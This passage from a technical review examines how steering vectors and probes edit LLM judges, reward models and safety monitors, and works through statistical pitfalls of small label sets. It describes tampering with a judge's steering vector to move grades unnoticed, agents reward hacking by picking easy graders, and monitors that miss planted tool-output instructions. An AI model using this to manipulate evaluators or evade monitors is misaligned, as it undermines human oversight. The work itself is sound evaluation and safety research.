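*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) made a fairer comparison on a different failure, in which a judge changes its verdict when the two responses swap places. For 534 pairs and four judges, a linear probe on the activations predicted these changes with AUCs from 0.62 to 0.85. A baseline trained on the same pairs used the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of its verdicts, its choice and the lengths of the responses. The probe beat it by 0.06 to 0.11, a real advantage but much smaller than the gap between 0.82 and 0.63. Without retraining, the probe reached 0.69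 to 0.85 on a second benchmark.

A developer could use such a probe to decide which verdicts to check in both orders, although Shaik and colleagues did not measure how much computation this would save. They also stress that their result is predictive. A probe can identify a fragile verdict from an activation even if changing that activation would not make the verdict sound.

### A judge that favours its own summaries

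Barzdukas and colleagues studied self-preference, a judge's tendency to choose its own output over another model's. They had Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 each write a one-sentence summary of each of 1,000 news articles, then asked Llama which summary in each pair was better. They ran the test both with and without information in the prompt identifying which summary Llama had written.

A judge can be right to prefer its own summary, so the study used the majority verdict of three other models (Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) as the reference and sorted Llama's verdicts into three groups. When Llama chose its own summary, the self-preference was justified if the majority also chose that summary and unjustified if the majority chose GPT-3.5's. The third group, agreement, contains the items where both Llama and the majority chose GPT-3.5's summary. The study discarded items on which a verdict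 changed with the order of the summaries.

They fitted vectors in two ways. The first is a difference of means, unbiased verdicts minus biased ones. The second starts from the desired verdict y₊ and the biased verdict y₋, and uses gradient descent to find a vector v that minimises

−log P(y₊ | x, v) − log(1 − P(y₋ | x, v))

The second method used only the 20% of unjustified cases in which Llama was most confident. The loss does not penalize the vector for overturning sound verdicts on other articles.

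Three of the four vectors flipped 97% of the unjustified self-preferences. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that each method flipped in each group. The last column shows how many verdicts would match the reference if those rates held for an invented set of 100 verdicts, with 20 unjustified self-preferences, 40 justified ones and 40 agreements.

| Method | Unjustified | Justified | Agreement | Matches in 100 |
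|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| DPO fine-tuning | 49 | 11 | 8 | 82 |
| Averaged vector, author named | 97 | 93 | 20 | 54 |
| Averaged vector, author hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 | 55 |
| Optimised vector, author named | 23 | 78 | 83 | 20 |
| Optimised vector, author hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 | 61 |
| Always choose GPT-3.5's summary | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 |

The averaged vectors act much like the rule in the last row, making Llama favour the other summary whether or not its own is better. The optimised vector for hidden authors preserves more of the justified self-preferences, but it also overturns half of the agreements, where Llama had correctly chosen the other summary. DPO corrected only half as many biased verdicts, but it is the only method that leaves the judge better than before in this example. It had the advantage of training on all three groups, which included verdicts to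 keep. The paper does not describe a separate test set.

Barzdukas and colleagues measured effectiveness (the share of biased verdicts corrected) and stability (the share of sound verdicts preserved). Both measures are needed because sound verdicts are usually more numerous, so spoiling a modest share of them can introduce more errors than correcting nearly all the biased ones removes. Overall accuracy would show the net loss but not its source. The table shows the vectors at one strength, and a different strength might give a better balance.

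The researchers also tried a prompt that warned Llama about self-preference. It corrected none of the unjustified verdicts, but according to the published table, it flipped 88% of the agreements and every justified self-preference. That would be a strange effect for a warning, so those two figures may be the shares of verdicts it left unchanged.

### Were the corrected verdicts biased?

The 97% depends on the reference verdicts being right. Barzdukas and colleagues checked 283 of them by hand and agreed with 80.2%. Agreement was 90.5% where both Llama and the reference chose GPT-3.5's summary, 84.7% for justified self-preferences, and only 43.8% for supposedly unjustified ones.

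People who disagreed with the reference normally agreed with Llama, because there were only two summaries to choose from. People therefore supported Llama's original choice in about 56% of the cases the study treats as bias, and an edit that flipped all of these verdicts would lower agreement with people in those cases to about 44%. The rates also imply that these cases made up only 11% to 22% of the checked verdicts, or roughly 30 to 60 cases.

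Even without self-preference, a judge that cannot tell which of two summaries is better will sometimes wrongly choose its own by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, tested this by taking cases where the judge's own answer was inferior and replacing it with another model's equally inferior answer. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, its original votes are not evidence of self-preference.

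Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. On the same collection of news articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average vote probability of 47%, 23 points lower than it gave inferior summaries by other models. The study did not test Llama-3.1-8B on these articles, but on other tasks that model's preference for its own inferior answers ranged from 9 points above the control to 8 points below it.

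Roytburg and colleagues warn that interventions may be targeting a judge's uncertainty instead of self-preference. A steering vector can have this problem if the "biased" examples used to fit it are mostly close calls. The difference between those examples and the comparison group will then partly represent difficulty, and adding the vector will disturb verdicts that have nothing to do with who wrote the text. A better-controlled set would contrast the judge's votes for its own poor answers with its votes for equally poor answers by others.

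### Control of the vector is control of the verdict

The same vector can remove a bias or install it, depending on the sign of α. For Llama-3.1-8B, v contains 4,096 numbers and takes up about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each, while the model's weights take up about 16 gigabytes. Someone who can change v or α can move grades by more than three points out of ten without changing the weights.

The change would be hard to notice from the text because the answers the judge reads stay the same, and about 95% or more of the outputs in Xu and colleagues' strongest forward tests were still valid grades. The researchers released only their analysis and prediction code and held back the parts suited to attacks.

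A steering vector needs the same protection as the judge's weights. A developer should restrict who can change it, record the approved vector, layer and strength, and confirm that the running judge uses them. The examples used to fit the vector also need protection because they determine its direction.

A fixed vector is a limited tool for manipulation. If it lowers every grade by a similar amount, it affects which answers pass more than how they rank. To favour particular answers, someone would have to apply the vector selectively or use one linked to something those answers share. The second option may require little. With the author named, one self-preference vector turned Llama against its own summaries in more than nine out of ten cases, including those where its own summary was better. A company that used such a judge to compare its model with a competitor's could decide the winner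 in the same way.

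## Editing monitors and classifiers

When a monitor's score passes a threshold, a person reviews the output or a program blocks the action. Otherwise nothing happens. Most of the outputs and actions a monitor scores are harmless. Its errors also differ in severity, since a miss may let a harmful action through, while a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time or stops legitimate work. An edit can therefore make a monitor match a set of labels more often and still make it less useful.

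### Recall, false alarms and the ROC curve

Recall is the share of bad cases that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. For a score s and a threshold τ,

recall = P(s > τ | bad) and FPR = P(s > τ | harmless)

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad. It also depends on the fraction π of all cases that are bad:

precision = π·recall / (π·recall + (1 − π)·FPR)

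Lowering the threshold never reduces recall or the FPR. Plotting recall against the FPR at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, while a good monitor's curve rises steeply towards the corner where recall is 1 and the FPR is 0. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the AUC described earlier, the chance of ranking a random bad case above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half.

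### Moving the threshold or ordering cases better

An edit can improve a monitor's agreement with labels by shifting its scores, for example by adding a constant to all of them. This moves the monitor to another point on the same ROC curve, which a developer could also do by changing the threshold. An edit can also rank more bad cases above harmless ones, which raises the curve. To measure only this improvement in ranking, a developer can set the thresholds of the edited and unedited monitors so that both have the same false positive rate, and then compare recall.

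Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, describe a shift that could be mistaken for an improvement. They tested whether moderation systems can distinguish insults from reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted community use with pride or affection. One system, Google's ShieldGemma, estimates the probability that a text violates a written policy, and they counted anything above 0.5 as a violation. They added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is allowed, to see whether the extra context would change the system's verdicts. This edits the prompt instead of the activations, but it raises the same question about the scores.

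The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for insults. The F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute this gain to lower violation probabilities overall, not better discrimination, because the system had been flagging too many reclaimed uses. They warn that it may now miss more insults. Lowering the probabilities can easily raise F1 here, since about 59% of the 300 posts were reclaimed uses and labelling every post as reclaimed would score 0.74. However, the probability fell further for reclaimed uses than for insults, so the ordering may have improved a little. Comparing the system before and after the edit at the same false positive rate could show whether it did, which the averages alone cannot.

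### One hundred bad transcripts in 100,000

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad. An edit raises its recall from 70% to 85% and its false positive rate from 1% to 3%.

| | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts flagged | 70 | 85 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | 999 | 2,997 |
| Total alarms | 1,069 | 3,082 |
| Precision | 6.5% | 2.8% |

The edit catches 15 more bad transcripts but raises 1,998 more false alarms, or about 133 for each extra catch. It is worth making only if missing a bad transcript is more than 133 times as harmful as a false alarm.

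A balanced labelled set would mainly show the gain. With 100 bad and 100 harmless transcripts, correct verdicts rise from 169 to 182 out of 200, and false alarms rise only from one to three. On the full set of 100,000 transcripts, accuracy falls from 99.0% to 97.0%. Accuracy is a poor guide on the full set too, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%.

These figures do not yet show whether the edit improved the ordering, because the unedited monitor would also catch more with a lower threshold. Suppose its scores for bad and harmless transcripts follow normal distributions of equal width. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, its recall at an FPR of 3% would be

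Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.70) + Φ⁻¹(0.99) − Φ⁻¹(0.97)) = Φ(0.52 + 2.33 − 1.88) ≈ 0.83

Changing the threshold would therefore provide 13 of the 15 points. Under the same assumption, the edited monitor's recall at the original FPR of 1% would be about 72%, two points higher than before the edit. Real scores may not follow this pattern, so a developer should measure both recalls.

### Why AUROC is not enough

AUROC compares two monitors without fixing a threshold, but it averages over the whole curve, including thresholds at which half the harmless cases would set off an alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) measured how much this matters, setting thresholds on separate data so that the false positive rate would stay below 5% with 95% confidence.

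A monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of them, and one that predicted a model's refusals had an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72%. Their thresholds were strict, with actual FPRs of 0.7% and 2.4%. Another monitor predicted whether an agent would follow an instruction planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC on individual runs was 0.922, but at the 5% FPR setting it caught none of the 38 test cases that contained a bad run.

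AUROC and recall can move in opposite directions. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor to do well at low FPRs, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao treats this result as exploratory, and a version aimed at the 5% setting reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%. A developer who compares edits by AUROC alone could pick the worse one.

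Comparing monitors at a low FPR requires many harmless cases. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. If all m scores fall in the lowest 95% of harmless scores, the threshold is too low to keep the FPR at 5%. The chance of this is 0.95^m, so keeping it below 5% requires at least 59 cases. For the 1% FPR in the transcript example, the same calculation gives 299.

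The false positive rate (FPR) should also be measured per item that a reviewer has to check. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each step of a harmless ten-step task, it will flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of such tasks. A threshold may also produce more false positives than intended on new tasks. In Gao's agent tests, two of the thresholds meant to keep the FPR below 10% produced rates of 19% and 20%.

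### Edited classifiers

Few published studies steer a monitor's activations directly, and none appears to compare the steered monitor with the unedited one at the same false positive rate (FPR). The nearest evidence comes from edits to ordinary classifiers and from methods that correct a monitor's verdicts without changing its activations.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) edited a text classifier whose training data allowed it to rely on gender. People inspected the sparse features the classifier used and set to zero the ones they judged irrelevant to its task. This worked as well as choosing the features with the help of gender labels. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) removed features from an image model in a similar way. It sought the largest accuracy gain in the group with the lowest accuracy, while letting accuracy in other groups fall by at most 4%.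 That limit resembles a false-alarm budget, but neither experiment involved rare bad cases or an alarm threshold.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) edits the verdicts of safety classifiers, which label a prompt and response as safe or unsafe. The method uses the classifier's last activation to estimate the probability that a verdict conflicts with a written policy, and reverses the verdict if that probability exceeds one half. It uses one linear probe for "safe" verdicts, where the only possible error is a missed violation, and another for "unsafe" verdicts, where the only possible error is a false alarm. Separate probes gave better agreement with the policy than a shared one in all 60 paired comparisons.

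GPT-5-Nano generated the policy labels used to train and test the probes. Sandoval and Topcu also compared the corrected verdicts with human labels, which they had not used for training. The table gives percentages before and after correction. "Misses caught" is the share of unsafe items the classifier had passed that the method then flagged.

| Dataset and classifier | Agreement with policy labels | Misses caught | FPR | Agreement with human labels |
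|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-Guard-3 | 86.4 → 92.6 | 70 | 4.9 → 8.0 | 89.2 → 92.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6 → 93.2 | 38 | 12.0 → 6.7 | 91.7 → 92.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7 → 92.0 | 81 | 1.8 → 8.8 | 81.3 → 91.6 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama-Guard-3 | 92.3 → 94.3 | 35 | 4.1 → 2.6 | 95.0 → 94.6 |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2 → 94.5 | 29 | 3.8 → 2.6 | 98.7 → 95.7 |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8 → 93.3 | 55 | 0.5 → 2.8 | 90.3 → 93.8 |

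Agreement with the policy labels rose in every row, but the false positive rate also rose in three of them. Beaver's largest gain came with almost five times as many false alarms, so a lower threshold might have produced part of that gain. The share of misses caught also leaves out any correct alarms that the method cancelled.

Llama-Guard-3 on WildGuardMix is a clearer case of better ordering. Its total error rate fell by 2.0 points, and the drop in FPR can account for at most 1.5 of them, so the rest must come from fewer misses. Moving a threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error at once. However, agreement with human labels fell slightly, so the ordering improved only when GPT-5-Nano is the standard.

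Sandoval and Topcu also tried probes that read only the classifier's score. Such a probe can do little more than move the threshold, and it caught 10 to 48 points fewer of the misses than probes that read activations. This suggests that the activations contain information about errors that is not in the score, although the two kinds of probe were not compared at the same FPR. Whether steering could use that information is an open question.

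### Detectors of reward hacking

Other monitors read the policy's own activations. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built one to detect reward hacking. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They encoded both copies' activations with sparse autoencoders and trained a linear classifier at each monitored layer to tell the copies apart. The monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags a response if the average is at least 0.5.

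The monitor was tested on model copies trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples, none of which it had seen. Its F1 against GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across three model families. F1 does not measure the false positive rate, and it depends on how common the hacks are. If 80% of responses were hacks, flagging everything would score 0.89. The classifiers also learned which copy had written a text, which is not quite the same as learning whether a particular response is a hack.

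In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) applied this kind of detector to agents. They gave agents household tasks in a text game and added options for cheating, such as choosing an easy grader. The monitor used the agent's activations to predict its next action. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest risk scores caught only 19.7% of bad next actions, which is no better than choosing steps at random. When the monitor also used details of the situation and the model's uncertainty about its next token, this rose to 30.6%.

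At this alarm budget, the reward-hacking signal alone caught 67.9% of explicit cheating, while the fuller set of measurements caught only 60.3%. Wilhelm and Kao favour adding uncertainty and context, partly because these additions improved average precision, which covers all thresholds rather than a single alarm budget. The published rates imply about 7,300 steps, of which 184 led to explicit cheating. The reward-hacking signal alone would flag nearly 1,500 steps and catch 125 of the 184, with about eleven false alarms for each catch.

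They also subtracted a reward-hacking direction from the agents' activations, which reduced cheating in some of them. This steered the policy, not the monitor.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use the same directions to detect a concept and to steer towards it, sometimes with only 64 labelled prompts. At each layer, they train a nonlinear predictor of the concept and find the directions in activation space that change its output most. They detect the concept by measuring activations along these directions and combining the results from all layers, and they steer by adding the directions to the activations.

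On one test of hallucinated answers, a detector using Llama-3.1-8B's activations was right 93.8% of the time. When asked directly, the same model was right 60.0% of the time and GPT-4o 65.2%. Part of this gap reflects training, because the detector was trained on labelled data and the prompted models were given none. The results are accuracies and F1 scores, so recall at a low false positive rate is unknown. Steering with the direction a detector uses also raises the problem described earlier for the coding agent, because the edit changes the detector's score whether or not it changes the behaviour.

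### Helping a monitor without editing it

Steering can also produce training data for a monitor. Safety classifiers need examples of bad responses, which well-trained models rarely write. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) fitted steering vectors for unfaithfulness to a source, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy, using 128 pairs of examples for each. They trained one detector on bad responses from the steered model and another on bad responses obtained by prompting, then compared the two.

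Detectors trained on the best steered data had a higher AUROC than those trained on prompted data for every concept except toxicity. However, this compares the best of 28 steering setups per concept with a single prompted one, and only 29 of all 112 steering setups beat prompting. Stronger steering usually made the responses less varied. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, the data that showed the target behaviour most strongly tended to produce worse detectors. Increasing the steering strength until the behaviour is obvious could therefore produce poor training data.

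Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, left the judge unedited and gave it a second answer to compare with the first. Their method, JUSSA, generates the second answer by steering the policy towards honesty. They fitted the steering vector on one example, using gradient descent to make an honest answer likely even after a prompt that invites a dishonest one. The developer needs access to the policy's activations but not the judge's, so the judge can be a closed model.

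In one experiment, a small Gemma model commented on 300 poems under two prompts, one asking for objectivity and one saying "I really like the poem", which encourages flattery. GPT-4.1-nano then rated each comment for sycophancy from 1 to 10. It scored the flattering comment higher for 42.3% of the poems when it saw one comment at a time, 76.7% when it also saw JUSSA's honest alternative to each comment, and 88.7% when it saw the objective and flattering comments together.

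Many of the judge's original scores were ties. Counting ties as half, as AUROC does, gives about 71% for single comments, 87% with JUSSA and 89% for direct comparison. The gain in ordering is still substantial, but these figures only cover comparisons between comments on the same poem, and a monitor has to apply one threshold to comments on every poem.

JUSSA also raised the average score from 2.46 to 6.00 for flattering comments and from 1.57 to 3.53 for objective ones. A monitor that kept a threshold of 3 would probably flag many more objective comments, so a developer would have to reset the threshold before comparing the two methods. Eshuijs and colleagues did not test the judge with an ordinary second answer, so some of the benefit may come from having any alternative to compare.

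Both approaches steer a generative model, which can have side effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering for an apparently harmless trait can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, especially when the vector overlaps with the direction linked to refusal. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026), Li and Kasneci reduced this damage by finding and removing the harmful part of the vector while keeping most of its intended effect.

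These results concern models that write text, but a language model used as a monitor could have a similar problem. An edit that corrects its treatment of one kind of output may make it less sensitive to another. Overall recall would barely fall if the affected harm were rare, so a developer should measure recall separately for each kind of harm.

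## What a small labelled set can and cannot show

Developers usually have few labels to guide an edit. *HARVE* fitted its directions on 157 pairs, and *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* used at most 130 examples per task. A score on so few examples is a rough estimate of the judge's quality, and it is less trustworthy when the developer also uses those examples to choose the edit.

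### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on a share p of all the pairs it might meet. On n independent labelled pairs, its score has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If the true score is 80%, the score measured on a random sample of 100 labels has a standard error of four percentage points, so about 95% of such samples will give a score within eight points of the true one. Halving that margin takes four times as many labels, and reducing it to two points takes about 1,500.

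*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research, where there is no answer key and expert time is expensive. The benchmark therefore had to use a set of this size. It has 92 pairs of proposals, and the model has to pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. On 92 independent pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The best of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and all the others, including later releases such as Opus 5 and Kimi K3, scored within that range.

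The margin of error is wider than this because the pairs are not independent. They use only 50 proposals, some of which appear in ten pairs, so a judge that misreads one proposal can get several pairs wrong. If n pairs come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation ρ, they are equivalent to only n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent pairs. With ten groups of ten and ρ = 0.3, the 100 pairs are equivalent to about 27 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from eight points to about 15.

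### Comparing an edited judge with the original

An edited judge and the original evaluate the same examples, so they share most of their sampling error. Verdicts that the edit leaves unchanged don't help determine which judge is better, and a paired test ignores them.

Take an edit that changes 16 verdicts out of 100, correcting 12 and breaking 4. Accuracy rises by eight points. If the edit were useless, each change would be as likely to break a verdict as to correct one, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more corrections would be

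(1820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.038

where the numerators count the ways to get 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 heads in 16 tosses. Allowing for an equally lopsided result in the other direction doubles this to a two-sided p-value of about 0.08. By the usual 5% standard, a gain of eight points on 100 labels is not quite enough to rule out luck.

The same gain in accuracy can also be much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many verdicts the edit corrects and how many it breaks. Eight corrections and no breakages give p = 0.008, while 30 corrections and 22 breakages, also a net gain of eight, give about 0.33. Most papers on editing judges report only the accuracies before and after, without the two counts needed to distinguish these cases.

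Sometimes the reported accuracies are enough to show that a gain is not statistically significant. Shinoda and colleagues reported that CIRM raised overall accuracy on RewardBench by 0.17 points for one reward model and 0.12 for the other. On a test of roughly 2,500 pairs, that is a net gain of about four pairs for the first model and three for the second. Even if CIRM had turned no correct verdicts into wrong ones, the p-values would be 0.125 and 0.25.

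Detecting a small improvement takes more labels than most of these studies had. If an edit changes 16% of verdicts and truly raises accuracy by five points, a developer needs about 500 pairs for an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05. But only the 80 or so pairs on which the original and edited judges disagree need a label, so a developer can run both judges on a large unlabelled set and send people only those pairs.

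### The cost of searching

The p-value of 0.08 is valid only if the developer settled on the edit before looking at the labels. In practice, developers try many layers, heads and strengths and keep whatever scores best.

Suppose a developer tests 100 configurations on 100 labelled examples. Each configuration changes 16 verdicts, and none is any better than the original judge. For each one, corrections minus breakages averages zero, with a standard deviation of √16 = 4, or four points of accuracy. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best configuration will look about 10 points better than the original. That gain will disappear on new examples. About four of the 100 configurations will make at least 12 corrections and at most 4 breakages, and the chance that at least one does is 98%.

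Real configurations are correlated. Steering at layer 14 and at layer 15, or with α = 5 and α = 6, changes mostly the same verdicts, so chance tends to raise or lower both measured accuracies together. If every pair of configurations has correlation ρ, the expected inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if they were independent. The table gives this inflation in points of accuracy, for useless edits with a standard deviation of four points.

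| Configurations tried | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 13.0 | 9.2 | 4.1 |

Even at ρ = 0.9, trying 100 configurations adds about three points, which is more than many of the overall gains in this literature. The effect is probably larger for searches over neurons or attention heads than for searches over strengths, since two sets of heads can have little in common. The 600-step search for attention heads and CIRM's 100 trials on 500 examples both created many opportunities for a configuration to score well by chance.

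Testing the chosen configuration on labels not used in the search removes the inflation. Shinoda and colleagues did this for the number of neurons by excluding their 500 tuning examples from the RewardBench test. Choosing medians by benchmark results was also a search. It had only three options, but the gains it could have inflated were small too. A developer with 100 labels can avoid this bias by holding half of them back, but the final score then has a margin of error of 11 points.

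Comparing models is also a search, so the best score may be partly luck. If all 19 models on TASTE had been guessing independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average, which is what Fable 5 scored. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did better than guessing, because with more reasoning its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it compared proposals and from 46% to 58% when it graded them one at a time. But those runs used the same 92 pairs, so they are not independent tests.

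### What 100 pairs leave open in a linear head

A further limit remains even if every label is correct and the judge gets them all right. In a reward model with a linear head, the score margin on labelled pair i is w·dᵢ, where

dᵢ = h(preferred) − h(rejected)

Now add to the head a vector u that is perpendicular to every dᵢ. Then

(w + u)·dᵢ = w·dᵢ + 0

and every labelled margin stays exactly the same, however long u is. One hundred differences span at most 100 dimensions. The activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model have 4,096, so there are at least 3,996 dimensions from which to choose u. Two reward models can agree to the last decimal place on all 100 pairs and disagree about almost anything else.

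In a three-dimensional example, the labelled differences are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the head is w = (1, 1, 0). Adding u = (0, 0, 5) to w leaves both margins at 1. On a new pair with difference d = (0.2, 0.1, −0.1), the margin falls from 0.3 to −0.2, so the verdict changes.

A perfect score on the fitting examples means even less. If the 100 differences are linearly independent, then for any set of 100 margins there is a head that produces them. A developer who can choose the whole head can therefore fit 100 labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random.

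The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is a multiple of dᵢ, so plain gradient descent changes w only by a combination of the labelled differences. HARVE's edit likewise stays within the span of the differences used to compute it. This prevents arbitrary changes to w, but it also leaves in place any error perpendicular to all the labelled differences, and such an error can't be detected from the labels.

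How much this matters depends on the new text. Activations are spread unevenly over the 4,096 dimensions, and pairs that resemble the labelled ones will differ mostly along directions the labels already cover. A difference pointing in a random direction would have only 100/4,096, or 2.4%, of its squared length in the labelled span. The outputs of a policy being optimised could fall anywhere between these two cases. No equally exact result exists for edits in earlier layers, but the layers after the edit are nonlinear, which gives it more ways to behave differently on new text.

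### Rare flaws

Suppose 1% of a policy's responses have some flaw that the judge mistakenly rewards. A random sample of 100 responses contains no example of it with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A best-of-64 draw from the same policy contains at least one with probability

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47

If the judge scores the flawed responses above all others, best-of-64 will return one for 47% of prompts. Flawed responses appear in the audit only as often as the policy produces them, but best-of-64 selects them for their high scores. This selection doesn't change the policy, though training the policy against the judge could make the flaw more common.

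An audit that finds nothing is weak reassurance. If the true rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would contain no flawed responses about 5% of the time, yet 86% of best-of-64 draws would contain at least one. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of these draws contain the flaw, a developer would have to check about 3,700 responses and find none. The agreement rate won't help either, because a flaw in 1% of responses affects at most about 2% of pairs, well inside the eight-point margin.

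### Whose judgement the labels record

All of this arithmetic treats the labels as correct. Suppose instead that 20% of them are wrong, independently of the judge's own mistakes. A judge with true accuracy a then agrees with the labels at a rate of

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

If 20% of binary labels are wrong at random, a perfect judge would agree with only 80% of them, and an edit that raised true accuracy by ten points would raise agreement by only six. The problem is worse if the labellers and the judge make the same mistakes. If both favour long answers, removing the judge's length bias will lower its agreement with the labels, and a developer who tunes for agreement will put the bias back.

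TASTE shows how hard it is to get good labels. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers from the other pair. Agreement was 53% before the discussions, hardly better than chance, and 68% afterwards among judgements where the researcher reported strong confidence.

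They credit the discussion and the confidence filter together. The discussion alone did not help, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards. Among strong-confidence judgements, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but these percentages come from only 76 and 65 comparisons, so chance could explain the rise.

The final benchmark keeps only pairs that one strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher 77% of the time, plus or minus about nine percentage points because the estimate uses only 85 pairs. Leaving out the close calls makes the labels more reliable, but an edit tuned on them gets no guidance on such pairs, which may be where a judge most needs it.

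Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify the causes of disagreement in the researchers' discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. Collecting more labels averages out the misreadings but does not resolve differences of taste, and with ten labellers the average may not represent the field.

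A judge can also learn the labeller's preferences instead of the task. When Baig and colleagues put some of the researchers' preferences in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol improved and Opus 5 did not. The models' written explanations often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Edits fitted to a few people's labels could encode the same shortcut, with no written explanation to reveal it.

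A low score on TASTE need not mean poor research judgement in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models by the results of experiments they designed for eight research problems, which a separate coding agent carried out. It measured how much computation each model needed to match the best human expert. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, but with only eight tasks, the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. TasteVal tests a different skill from TASTE, because the research problem is fixed and the model does not choose between proposals. Scoring by results removes the labeller's taste, but each task could take up to 40 hours on an H100 graphics processor.

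Another option is to collect many rough labels and a few trusted ones, as in SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judging whether the method in a research proposal is sound. It has 1,099 proposals with labels derived from reviewers' assessments, and experts judged 327 of them from the proposal alone. At 80% agreement, the sampling margin would be 2.4 points on the full set and 4.3 on the expert subset. The larger set measures agreement with the rough labels more precisely, but it cannot correct any error those labels share.

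When a language model writes the pairs, the labels usually come from the instructions it was given. The 920 test pairs in each part of PreferenceHack, for example, measure precisely how a judge handles GPT-4o-mini's version of one bias. The hedging pairs that Fein and colleagues used to fit a direction all have the same opening words, so even a thousand of them would provide no evidence about other hedges, such as "probably" or "it may be that".

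### When a dozen examples are enough

Such uniform pairs do have an advantage, which is that it takes very few of them to find a direction. Suppose each pair's activation difference is the true feature vector μ plus random noise, and the noise has average squared length S. Averaging n pairs leaves noise of squared length about S/n. In a space with thousands of dimensions that noise is nearly perpendicular to μ, so the cosine between the fitted direction and the true one is about

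1 / √(1 + S/(n‖μ‖²))

If the two texts in a pair differ only in a short phrase, the noise may be only as long as the signal, so that S equals ‖μ‖². Twelve pairs then give a cosine of 0.96. If the texts also differ in content and the noise is three times as long as the signal, 12 pairs give 0.76, and reaching 0.96 takes about 100. This may partly explain why 12 examples produced most of the gain for the judge built by overwriting attention heads.

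A dozen labels can also be enough to confirm a repair if the flaw is consistent. If the original judge fails on 12 new examples and the edited judge gets all 12 right, the paired test gives p = 0.0005, and the edited judge's true success rate on examples of that kind is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. If the edit's strength and direction were fixed in advance, no search has inflated this result, and an edit with one adjustable number has little room to fit noise in the labels. These 12 examples cannot show whether the edit damaged anything else.

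The edit must also be able to correct the flaw. Fein and colleagues' linear edit also reduced a bias about the position of an answer, but it did not correct sycophancy or a reward model's tendency to favour or penalise text that resembles a particular language model's writing. More examples of those two flaws would give a more precise measure of the failure, but a projection along one direction would still not correct them.

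## Why an edited judge can pass its test and still mislead a policy

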